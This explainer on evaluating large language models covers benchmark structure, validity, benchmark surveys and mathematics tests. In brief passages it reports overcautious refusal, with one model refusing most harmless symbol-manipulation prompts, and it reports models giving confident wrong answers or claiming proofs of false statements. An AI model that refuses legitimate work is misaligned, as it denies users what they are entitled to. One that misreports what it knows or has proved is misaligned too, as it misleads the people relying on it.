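# Surveys of evaluation methods for large language models, and the case for domain-specific assessment

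## What an evaluation is made of

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it on very large collections of text, after which it can translate a letter, write code or answer a question about tax law, although nobody programmed it specifically for these tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. People cannot tell from the training what a model will do well or badly, so they have to test it. Any organised test of a model is an evaluation. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models.

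An explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives several reasons for running evaluations. A company may want to know whether a model suits a particular task. Researchers compare scores from year to year to see how fast the field is moving, and developers and governments look for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in software. Consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST that was open for comment until March 2026.

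*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides a benchmark into parts that apply to almost any evaluation. The phenomenon is the ability or property that the test is meant to measure. The task consists of items, the single questions or jobs that the model has to do. The metric turns the model's answers into a number, and the claim is what someone concludes about the phenomenon from that number. Another part, easy to overlook, is the prompt, the text that the model receives, which contains the item and usually some instructions around it.

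### GSM8K, part by part

GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, is simple enough to show all of these parts. OpenAI released it with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) because models at the time did poorly on multi-step arithmetic. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer about 8,500 short word problems, written by people along with worked solutions. Each problem takes two to eight steps, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. Developers may train their models on 7,473 of the problems, and the other 1,319 are for testing.

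Here is an item of the same kind, written for this purpose:

> A café buys 2 crates of lemons. Each crate holds 2 bags, and each bag holds 15 lemons. The café uses 12 lemons for cakes and presses the rest into juice, with 4 lemons to a glass. It sells each glass for $3. How many dollars does the café take in from the juice?

Two crates of 2 bags make 4 bags, and 4 bags of 15 lemons make 60 lemons. Taking away 12 leaves 48, enough for 12 glasses. Those glasses bring in $36, and the stored answer is 36.

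"Multi-step" covers more than the five sums. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, split the solving of a GSM8K problem into four stages. The solver first reduces the story to quantities and how they relate, leaving out the café and the lemons. It then plans the operations, puts the numbers into the plan, and computes. They found internal states in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that change in roughly this order. A mistake at any stage can make the answer wrong, and marking the answer wrong doesn't show which stage failed.

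Testers first differ in how they write the prompt. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) put five solved examples before every question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) gave no examples and told the models to return the final number in a set format. The permitted length of the reply also matters. Zhang and colleagues raised their software's default limit from 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,000 because some models ran out of room before finishing their working.

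The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the stored answer. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), which uses GSM8K as one of its tests, describes a common method in which a short program picks out the last number in the reply and compares it with the stored one. This is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but the program can pick out the wrong number. If a reply ends "so the café takes $36 from its 12 glasses", the program takes 12 as the answer instead of 36 and marks the reply wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had people pick out such badly formatted answers by hand for some of their models, their findings did not change much.

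Exact match works only when there is a single right answer, which an essay or a lesson plan does not have. Testers can instead use human rating, in which people grade the answers or choose the better of two. On the Chatbot Arena, a website that CSET describes, visitors put their own questions to two chatbots and vote. Testers often write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, to keep graders to the same standard. Because human graders are slow and expensive, many testers now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

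Golsefid used a judge model with a rubric to grade replies to maths questions that have no answer. The judge gave 1 point to a reply that openly rejected the question, 0.75 to one that expressed doubt, 0.25 to one that stayed on topic but missed the problem, and 0 to a confident answer. The rubric is clear, but the judge, gpt-4o-mini, was also one of the four models being tested, and no human graders checked its marks.

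### What a right answer establishes

Suppose a model reads the café problem and correctly answers 36. The problem has no options to pick from, so a blind guess would almost never be right. A high score over 1,319 such items is good evidence that the model can usually find the answers to problems like these, at least with this prompt.

A correct final answer is limited evidence of how the model reached it. If a problem has 2 crates with 2 bags in each, a model that adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them still gets 4 bags and the correct final answer of 36. With 3 crates, the same mistake would give 5 bags instead of 6. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

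In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach right answers through invalid working, using problems where a program can check every step. They trained small models on artificial grade-school problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. On familiar lengths, right answers and valid working nearly always went together. At 23 operations, the main model still got 58% of the answers right, but 31.6% of those right answers came with invalid working. More than half of the invalid solutions had correct arithmetic but used quantities that the step did not call for. These models were tiny by current standards, so the 31.6% figure should not be assumed to apply to commercial models. Invalid written working also does not prove that the model did no useful computation internally. Still, the result shows that a correct answer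 does not guarantee that the written working is valid.

A model's score may also be inflated by contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in its training data. This is hard to avoid when both the training text and the benchmark come from the internet. Zhang and colleagues tested for it by commissioning 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and keeping them private. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a gap might also come from imperfect matching between the two sets. In timed tests, however, people solved slightly more of the new problems (4.36 in 15 minutes, against 4.07), so the new set was probably not harder in any obvious way. Phi-2, one of the affected models, still solved over half of the new problems, so memorisation did not explain all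 of its performance. Private test data remains a popular remedy. Defense One (2026) reported on a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data meant to stay out of training, beginning with image analysis.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GSM8K was saturated by about 2024, with leading models scoring around 95%. At scores that high, errors in the test itself start to matter. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 300 GSM8K items and rejected 26 as badly written. One describes ten cow stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls". Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems were broken. The same thing is now happening with much harder benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed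 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and traced 63% of the cases they audited to errors in the benchmarks. On the corrected sets, GPT-5.6-Sol solved over 90% of the problems within four attempts.

Robustness is the degree to which answers stay right when the wording, format or conditions of a task change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and found that new numbers in particular lowered scores. Adding a clause that only looked relevant (for the café, say, "it had bought 10 fewer lemons the week before") cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested newer models on competition problems with the text altered in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, largely because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating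 symbols. Those refusals are failures, but they are hardly evidence of weak mathematics.

What an evaluation can show depends on all its parts. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, and think contamination has probably helped raise scores. They seem right to be more wary of stretching the result from "maths problems" to "logical reasoning".

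### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the phenomenon it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so test designers have to argue that their questionnaire captures it. Because no single check can establish this, psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity, and writers on AI have adopted them.

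Face validity, the simplest kind, means that a test looks like a sensible test of the phenomenon to someone who reads it. The café problem has face validity because a teacher would recognise it as an exercise in reasoning with numbers.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items represent all important parts of what the test is meant to measure. GSM8K uses only basic arithmetic and requires no proofs. It covers grade-school word problems fairly well but leaves out most of mathematical reasoning, so its content validity depends on which of the two it is claimed to measure.

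Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the real setting. Many medical benchmarks use licensing exam questions, which present the relevant findings together in one paragraph, and this seldom happens on a ward. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) checks popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and reports significant gaps.

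Predictive validity is the extent to which a score forecasts later performance. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American competition exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score would be a poor forecast of how well it performs on problems with larger numbers. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the question is whether the score predicts a model's performance in deployment.

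The last two kinds, convergent and discriminant validity, are assessed together by comparing results from many tests. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same phenomenon, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through dozens of benchmarks and compared the rankings. Reasoning benchmarks showed convergence, ranking the models in similar orders. Pairs of bias benchmarks often showed almost no agreement or even ranked the models in opposite orders, though this may be because "bias" covers several different things.

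BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, is an example of poor discriminant validity. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable". A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that just reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. BBQ has high face validity, which shows that face validity can be a poor guide to what a test measures. Tests of refusal (whether a model turns down dangerous requests) and over-refusal (whether it also turns down harmless ones) had much better discriminant validity. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so the two measure different things.

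Reliability, which means getting the same score on a second run, is different from all of this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can consistently give the same score and still cover only part of its claimed scope.

### Surveys, and the two kinds of test they list

To test a model, someone gives it a set of items and scores the answers. The writer of a survey reads published tests and results, sorts them, and reports what they have in common and where they disagree. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by what to evaluate (reasoning, ethics, medicine, education and so on), where to evaluate it (the datasets and benchmarks), and how to carry out the evaluation. The survey is mainly for researchers who develop models and tests. A company that needs a test for its own purposes can also use a survey as a catalogue, as can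 an official who wants to know whether a test for some risk exists.

A survey is only as reliable as the results it reports, so if a benchmark has broken items, the survey repeats the distorted score. Surveys also go out of date quickly. Chang and colleagues' verdicts on what ChatGPT can do, for example, describe the 2023 version. The categories are also a matter of choice, and Chang and colleagues say that other taxonomies are possible.

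A general-purpose benchmark tests a model on many subjects, or on an ability that supposedly underlies them all. The standard example is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to computer science. CSET describes such benchmarks as ways to track progress over time rather than to judge whether a model is fit for a particular task. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports a harsher view, that the label "general purpose" is itself deceptive because it hides the biases and subjective interpretations in the data.

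A domain-specific evaluation is a test built around the work of one field and judged by that field's standards. A test on a medical subject does not necessarily qualify. A medical licensing exam, for example, covers what doctors know but little of their daily work.

Suppose a pupil working on the café problem adds the crates to the bags but still gets 36. Exact match gives full marks because 36 is the correct answer. A maths teacher would want to catch the mistake, work out what the pupil was thinking, and perhaps ask what happens with 3 crates. A school choosing an AI tutor needs to know whether the model can do that, and no item in GSM8K tests it.

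## How the surveys divide the field

Chang and colleagues surveyed evaluations of ChatGPT and its rivals less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They address three questions and give the most space to "what to evaluate". They sort the evaluations into seven areas: natural language processing (tasks such as translation and summarising); robustness, ethics, bias and trustworthiness; social science; natural science and engineering; medicine; agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in steps; and "other applications". Language tasks come first because most evaluation research up to then dealt with them. Education is grouped under "other applications", with search engines, personality tests and game design.

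Under "where to evaluate", the survey lists 46 popular benchmarks. It classifies 17 as covering general language tasks, 23 as covering something more specific, and 6 as being for models that take in more than text. Under "how to evaluate", it divides methods into automatic and human evaluation, depending on whether a computer can calculate the score. It proposes six criteria for human graders: accuracy, relevance, fluency, transparency, safety and alignment with human values.

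Chang and colleagues also report that models wrote fluent text and did well at arithmetic, but were poor at abstract reasoning and at languages that don't use the Latin script. In one exam study covered by the survey, ChatGPT answered 83% of the simplest questions correctly and 10% of the most demanding ones. These results are now out of date, but a more modest conclusion has lasted better. Chang and colleagues found no evidence that any one benchmark or procedure was the most useful, only that they differed in character and purpose.

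Other groups divided the field differently in the same year. Guo and colleagues used three headings: knowledge and capability, alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want), and safety. The Singapore-based AI Verify Foundation published a catalogue with five headings.

### From tasks to capabilities

Older language programs each did one job, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative or picking out the names in a news story, and each job had its own test. A large language model does all these jobs by answering prompts, and anyone can invent a new prompt, so a list of jobs would never end. For this reason, Cao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, group tests by five abilities that the jobs draw on: knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, multimodal understanding (making sense of images and other material besides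 text) and safety. The traditional language tasks that came first in the 2023 list are now only a part of instruction following.

The surveys describe a second change, from manual to automated testing. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74% to 95% within two years, and people can't write new test sets by hand fast enough to keep up. Researchers have therefore begun to generate test items with software and increasingly use LLM judges to grade the answers.

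Neither change solves what Cao and colleagues call the evaluation generalization issue. They argue that developers improve models by adding computing power and data, with no obvious limit so far, while a test set has to stay small enough to run. As models get better, a fixed test covers a smaller share of what they can do. Two models of equal overall ability may then get quite different scores because one is stronger in the part that the test covers or was trained on the test items.

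The argument requires only that models improve faster than people can write tests, not that they improve without limit. Mathematics is a clear example. In April 2025, Cao and colleagues described FrontierMath, a set of problems by expert mathematicians, as the hardest existing mathematics benchmark. The best reasoning models solved about 3% of it. A harder part, Tier 4, followed in July 2025, with a top score of about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that part saturated.

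Cao and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. Researchers can try to predict a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones on carefully chosen tasks, or they can consider effort as well as success. The Model Utilization Index, which some of the same researchers proposed, estimates how much effort an answer took from the model's inner workings. If two models do equally well, the index rates the one that needed less effort as more able, in the hope that this helps indicate how they would perform on tasks outside the test.

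Both ideas are about ability in general. A school that wants an AI tutor may not care how much of the model's total ability a test covers. A small test could be enough for the school if its items come from tutoring.

### 283 benchmarks in three classes

Cao and colleagues treat law and finance as places where a model's knowledge may be deep or shallow, so tests of them go under knowledge. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, give such fields a class of their own. They sort 283 benchmarks into three classes:

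- **General capabilities:** language, knowledge and reasoning.
- **Domain-specific:** natural sciences, humanities and social sciences, and engineering and technology.
- **Target-specific:** risk and reliability, agents, and a mixed group that includes travel planning, online shopping and music.

"Domain-specific" here refers only to subject matter, a looser definition than the one given earlier. GSM8K qualifies because it tests mathematics, although it consists of grade-school word problems rather than professional tasks.

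The part on agents sorts benchmarks into four groups. Some test a single ability, such as planning or controlling a smartphone. Others require several abilities together, test professional work, or test safety. This division roughly repeats the plan of the whole survey, and it causes some benchmarks to be listed twice. For example, BixBench, a set of 296 data analysis tasks in biology, counts as both a biology benchmark and an agent benchmark.

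Ni and colleagues make three main criticisms of the benchmarks they list. Contamination inflates scores, many items favour particular languages and cultures, and too few benchmarks check whether a model's reasoning is credible or test it in a situation that changes as it acts. They also think each class has a typical weakness. General benchmarks give up depth for breadth, domain-specific ones may become too specialised, and target-specific ones are hard to make both technically rigorous and relevant to real use.

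### What the surveys count

How far such conclusions can be trusted depends partly on how the writers chose their material. Ni and colleagues call their work a systematic review. In medicine, where the term is most established, systematic reviews list their search terms and their rules for including a study so that others can repeat the search. Ni and colleagues give neither, and describe the 283 benchmarks only as "representative". Chang and colleagues say they selected popular benchmarks and very likely missed some. Cao and colleagues also expect omissions, and ask readers to send corrections to a list they keep online.

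| Survey | Date | Works listed | Top categories | Education | Mathematics | Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | July 2023 | 46 benchmarks, plus evaluation papers | Seven task areas | 4 papers, under "other applications" | 8 papers, under natural science and engineering | No category |
| Cao and colleagues | April 2025 | An open list, kept online | Knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, multimodal understanding, safety | No category of its own among the five | One of seven kinds of reasoning | No category of its own among the five |
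| Ni and colleagues | August 2025 | 283 benchmarks | General, domain-specific, target-specific | 2 benchmarks | 13 benchmarks, plus 3 under reasoning | No contest problems; one set from biology |

Only two of the 283 benchmarks in Ni and colleagues' survey cover education, compared with 23 for logical reasoning and 7 for law. E-Eval has 4,352 multiple-choice questions on subjects taught in Chinese schools. EduBench has about 4,000 tasks, such as correcting a student's errors, grading work and writing teaching material. Ni and colleagues call education underexplored and EduBench's framework coarse.

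The counts also depend on who compiled the survey. It lists five benchmarks for intellectual property, a much narrower field than education, and members of the survey's team had worked on four of them. They had also worked on E-Eval. Listing one's own work isn't improper, especially in a small field, but a different team would probably have produced a different list.

Mathematics is covered far better, with 13 entries that range from GSM8K to FrontierMath. None of them is a modelling benchmark, which would require a model to turn a real situation into assumptions and equations, solve them and check the result. The only entry with modelling as its stated focus is BioPreDyn-bench, a set of six problems in systems biology. It dates from 2015, before large language models existed, and its metric is the distance between predicted and measured values.

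Ni and colleagues seem to have merged two benchmarks with nearly the same name. They praise FEABench for moving from correct answers to building a valid physical model in simulation software, but the paper they cite for it is about adding new features to existing software projects. The tables contain other errors. GSM8K is listed with 85,000 problems, ten times the real number, and GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, has 448 items in one table and 1,100 in another, with no explanation. Anyone who plans to use a benchmark from such a list should check the original paper.

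### The same benchmark under different headings

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. Chang and colleagues discuss it under factuality, as part of natural language processing, while Cao and colleagues put it under knowledge. Ni and colleagues treat it as a test of hallucination (the tendency of models to make things up), which they place under risk and reliability. All of these placements make sense, because a model that repeats a misconception lacks a piece of knowledge and may also mislead the person who asked.

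Even a single survey can put similar benchmarks in different categories. Ni and colleagues list GSM8K as domain-specific, but its altered version, GSM-Symbolic, as a test of general reasoning. They list Mathador-LM, a number game, in both categories, describing its items as coming from people in the first table and as generated by a program in the second. C-Eval and CMMLU both test knowledge of many academic subjects in Chinese, yet Chang and colleagues label C-Eval a general benchmark and CMMLU a specific one.

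Most of these are not mistakes. Each benchmark has a subject, an ability it tests, a format and a purpose, and a survey that lists each benchmark only once has to sort by one of them. The headings can mislead readers who take them for natural divisions. For example, someone who looks for mathematics tests only under "mathematics" in the survey by Ni and colleagues will miss GSM-Symbolic.

### A modelling problem in each scheme

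In a mathematical modelling contest, teams of students get an open question about a real situation and a few days to write a report on it. Here is a short problem of that kind, written for this purpose:

> A town of 40,000 people has money for 12 public defibrillators. Where should it put them? Write a report for the town council. State your assumptions, build a mathematical model, test it, and recommend a plan.

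A team has to decide first what a good plan would achieve. It might want to reach as many people as possible within three minutes, or it might give more weight to places where older people gather. It then has to find or estimate the missing data, write down equations, compute a plan, and see how much the plan changes when the assumptions do. Finally it has to explain all this to people who are not mathematicians. There is no stored answer, and two very different reports could both be good. (Grading such reports is a subject in itself, which comes later.)

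In Chang and colleagues' scheme, the problem most obviously belongs under mathematics, within natural science and engineering. It also fits under natural language processing, which covers both reasoning and writing text such as the report. If the model may search for data and run code, the problem also belongs with agents, and its subject could even put it under medicine. The problem is easier to classify under "how to evaluate", since no program can calculate the score and people must judge the report. But none of the six criteria for human graders quite fits. Accuracy concerns agreement with known facts, whereas the report has to assume how fast a passer-by can run for help. A grader would want to know whether that assumption is reasonable and how much the report's conclusion depends on it.

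Under Cao and colleagues' division, the problem requires at least three capabilities. The model needs knowledge of cardiac arrest and of how people move around a town. It needs several of the seven kinds of reasoning they list, including mathematics, coding and planning. It also has to follow the instructions for the report, and if the council supplies a map, it needs multimodal understanding. Cao and colleagues allow for tests that combine capabilities, and the problem probably belongs there. A model could score well on each capability separately and still fail to combine them. For instance, it might not detect that its calculations have put three defibrillators in the same street.

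The defibrillator problem could go in more places in Ni and colleagues' scheme than in any other. It could go under mathematics, engineering, the agent benchmarks that require several abilities, or applied and contextual reasoning, which they describe as the use of reasoning in a complex, noisy and practical world. That last description fits the problem well, but the benchmarks in the category have little in common with it. They include HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from different documents, and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

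Some of the benchmarks in the survey cover parts of the modelling process. PhysicsArena, a benchmark of physics problems with diagrams, scores three stages separately: identifying the variables, modelling the physical process, and solving. LLM-SRBench tests whether models can find equations that fit a set of data. HARDMath contains graduate problems in applied mathematics. A reader could form a rough picture of modelling ability from these benchmarks, but would learn little about how well a model chooses its own assumptions or explains a plan to a council.

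The problem fits several categories in every scheme, but the other problems in those categories don't resemble it. The schemes have room for modelling, but that is little evidence that anybody has built a test of it.

### Why the headings do not show what is missing

Survey writers can only sort papers that exist, so their headings tend to cover topics with many papers. Those are the topics where researchers can build a benchmark at reasonable cost, which requires a supply of test items and a cheap way to score them.

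The survey by Ni and colleagues contains plenty of evidence for this, although they don't draw the conclusion themselves. Most of the law benchmarks reuse data from legal competitions or public collections of legal texts, much of it assembled before large language models existed. Patent offices in the United States and Europe let anyone download patents in bulk through a software interface, which helps explain why patents dominate the work on intellectual property. Logical reasoning has the most entries, and Ni and colleagues observe that most of its benchmarks rely on controlled settings in which correctness is unambiguous, so a program can mark the answers. Tests of knowledge usually use multiple-choice questions for the same reason.

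Mathematics shows the same pattern. Of the 13 benchmarks, 10 are scored fully automatically, one uses an LLM judge, and two combine methods. Automatic scoring does not suit a report on defibrillators, which someone has to read in full and which two competent readers may grade differently. The survey's lack of modelling benchmarks is what one would expect if the effort of scoring decides which benchmarks get built. It does not show that modelling matters less than, say, the logic puzzles that fill much of the reasoning table.

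The surveys do point out gaps. Ni and colleagues ask for law benchmarks that compare legal systems, finer-grained education benchmarks based on real teaching, tests of whole engineering projects from the first requirements to maintenance, and studies of people and AI working together. These requests are sensible, but they come from the writers' knowledge of the fields rather than from the classification. Where the writers lacked that knowledge or did not think of a particular kind of work, the tables would not have helped them notice the gap. For example, the survey discusses mathematics at length but does not mention modelling contests.

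Finding gaps more reliably requires a list that does not come from the benchmarks. LawBench, a test of Chinese law, starts from Bloom's taxonomy, an education research scheme whose current version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. LawBench's 20 tasks fall under three levels, memorising, understanding and applying the law. Comparing these with Bloom's six shows that LawBench has no separate level for judging an argument or drafting a new document. CaseGen, another benchmark in the survey, partly fills that gap with tasks in which models draft defence statements and the reasoning for a judgment.

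For education, the outside list might describe what teachers do in a week. For modelling, it might set out the stages a team goes through between the question and the report. Making such lists also involves choices, and experts will argue over them, but a survey can use them to identify what existing benchmarks miss, which it cannot do from a list of those benchmarks alone.

### What the surveys are good for

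Chang and colleagues wanted to collect what people had learned about where models succeed and fail, and to help researchers see new trends and problems. They say plainly that they did not set out to find the best benchmark. A survey of this kind gives readers an overview of the field but does not establish whether a model or benchmark is fit for a particular job. It would be unfair to fault the surveys for not doing something their writers did not attempt.

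The surveys work well as orientation. Few people have time to read the papers behind 283 benchmarks, and Ni and colleagues tabulate the size, language, source of items, format and scoring method of most of them. A good survey can also pass on corrections that readers of the original paper might miss. For example, Chang and colleagues mention a study that claimed GPT-3.5 could solve MIT exams in mathematics and engineering, and add that the researchers had accidentally put the correct answers into the prompts.

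Despite their flaws, the categories also change from one survey to the next in ways that reflect what researchers worry about in a given year. In 2023, agents were a short section on models that could call a calculator or a search engine. By 2025, they had a large table and four subdivisions, while translation and summarising had moved from the front of the survey to a footnote.

The school that wants an AI tutor can find EduBench within a few minutes in the survey by Ni and colleagues. It can also learn there that one language model generated the items and another, DeepSeek-V3, graded the answers, and then decide whether to read the EduBench paper. It would still have to look at the items and ask some of its teachers to grade a sample of answers before letting the scores influence its choice.

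## How knowledge and reasoning are tested

The surveys list hundreds of tests of knowledge and reasoning, but most require a model to pick an option, recall a fact, work out an answer or write a proof. Each of these forms has its own shortcut that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Multiple-choice exams

Each MMLU question has four possible answers. The model replies with a letter, and a program checks it against the answer key. The simplest shortcut, guessing, raises the score. If a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, it gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right on average and scores 70%. In general, a model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses among m options on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/m on average. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has ten options per question,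 so a model that could answer the same 60% share there would score only 64%.

The formula also helps interpret human scores. GPQA Diamond has the 198 hardest GPQA questions, each with four options. The benchmark list accompanying *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts, even with web access. People who knew about 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 34%.

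The options can also reveal the answer. Ni and colleagues describe WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 items that test whether a model can tell what a word such as "it" refers to. In "The wolf chased the sheep because it was hungry", a model can pick the wolf just because wolves and hunger often occur together in text. WinoGrande's makers used an algorithm to filter out items that word association could solve. The makers of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, generated wrong options that look plausible to a model but absurd to a person. Such filters remove only the clues they can detect. Even an item without these clues tests whether a model recognises an answer, which is easier than producing one.

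Many of these exams are now too easy for the strongest models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks, because the test was saturated. The current index includes HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. The model being tested writes its own answers instead of choosing from options, and a language model checks whether they match the stored ones.

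### Short factual questions

When a question isn't multiple-choice, a model can decline to answer if it lacks the knowledge. AA-Omniscience v1.1 tests each model, without search tools, on 3,000 short questions in subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. It grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these counts. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

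Suppose two models each get 100 questions. Model A knows 56 of the answers and guesses the other 44, getting 4 right. Model B knows 60 and answers "I don't know" to the other 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 40 | 0 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Guessing rate | 40/40 = 100% | 0/40 = 0% |
| Net score | 20 | 60 |

The two models have the same accuracy, although model A has less knowledge. Someone who relied on model A would get 40 false answers with nothing to distinguish them from the true ones.

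When it introduced the benchmark in November 2025, Artificial Analysis argued that scoring only correct answers encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above one half.

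Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave guessing rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Each rate is a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not of the whole test.

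Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score than Claude Opus 5.5 (54 against 48) despite being less accurate, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Gemini's accuracy was 58%, and it answered only about 5% of all questions wrongly. Claude's net score and its guessing rate of 50% imply an accuracy of about 65%, with wrong answers to about 17% of questions. A model can also learn to guess less often without learning many new facts. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis found that the guessing rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% to 51%, while accuracy had risen only modestly.

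The guessing rate counts every incorrect answer as a guess, even when the model had learned something false and had no reason to doubt it. A model can also reduce its rate to zero by refusing every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy. The Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the avoidance of guessing 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, so a model that refused every question would earn as much as one that answered half correctly and half incorrectly. Few people would find the two equally useful, but they would also have the same net score of zero.

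### Problems with a single final answer

Tests of reasoning usually score only the final answer. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely, but a model can still reach the right number by a wrong method.

A standard puzzle asks for the greatest number of regions a circle can be cut into by straight lines joining every pair of five points on it. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4 and four give 8. A model that notices the doubling will answer 16, which is correct, but it would then answer 32 for six points, when the correct answer is 31. A test that asks only about five points therefore gives full marks for a false rule. This kind of shortcut also works on advanced problems, because a model can compute small cases, spot a pattern and assume that it continues.

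The makers of final-answer tests keep finding harder material. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on each of two high-school contests, AIME and HMMT. The best score on MathArena's Apex set, 12 contest problems that none of the tested models could solve in August 2025, had reached 80%. The ArXivMath set turns results from new research papers into questions, and GPT-5.5 answered 74% of them correctly. Final-answer questions can only cover results that come down to a number, a formula or a specific mathematical object, which excludes many theorems.

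### Proofs

In a proof problem, the model has to show why a given statement is true. The score depends on the whole argument, so spotting a pattern in small cases earns little credit. Progress on these problems has been even faster. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best model scored just under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. Because the contest has only six problems, it is better for tracking progress over time than for ranking models with similar scores.

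A convincing proof can hide a gap, and the later discussion of grading covers how well people and judge models find such gaps. Testers can also check for the tendency behind many bad proofs, claiming success regardless. MathArena's BrokenArXiv set takes 87 statements from recent papers, alters each to make it false, and asks the model to prove it. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says it cannot prove it. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on the 2026 Olympiad, passed only 38% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed less than 5% of the time, while GPT-5.5 reached 72%. Like wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, these failures occur when models answer but should decline, and a contest in which every statement is true cannot reveal them.

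In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research mathematics problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. Thirty experts graded the results, and a wrong proof scored worse than no proof. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil's score reflects a lot of extra computing as well as the model, so cost is part of what the test measured.

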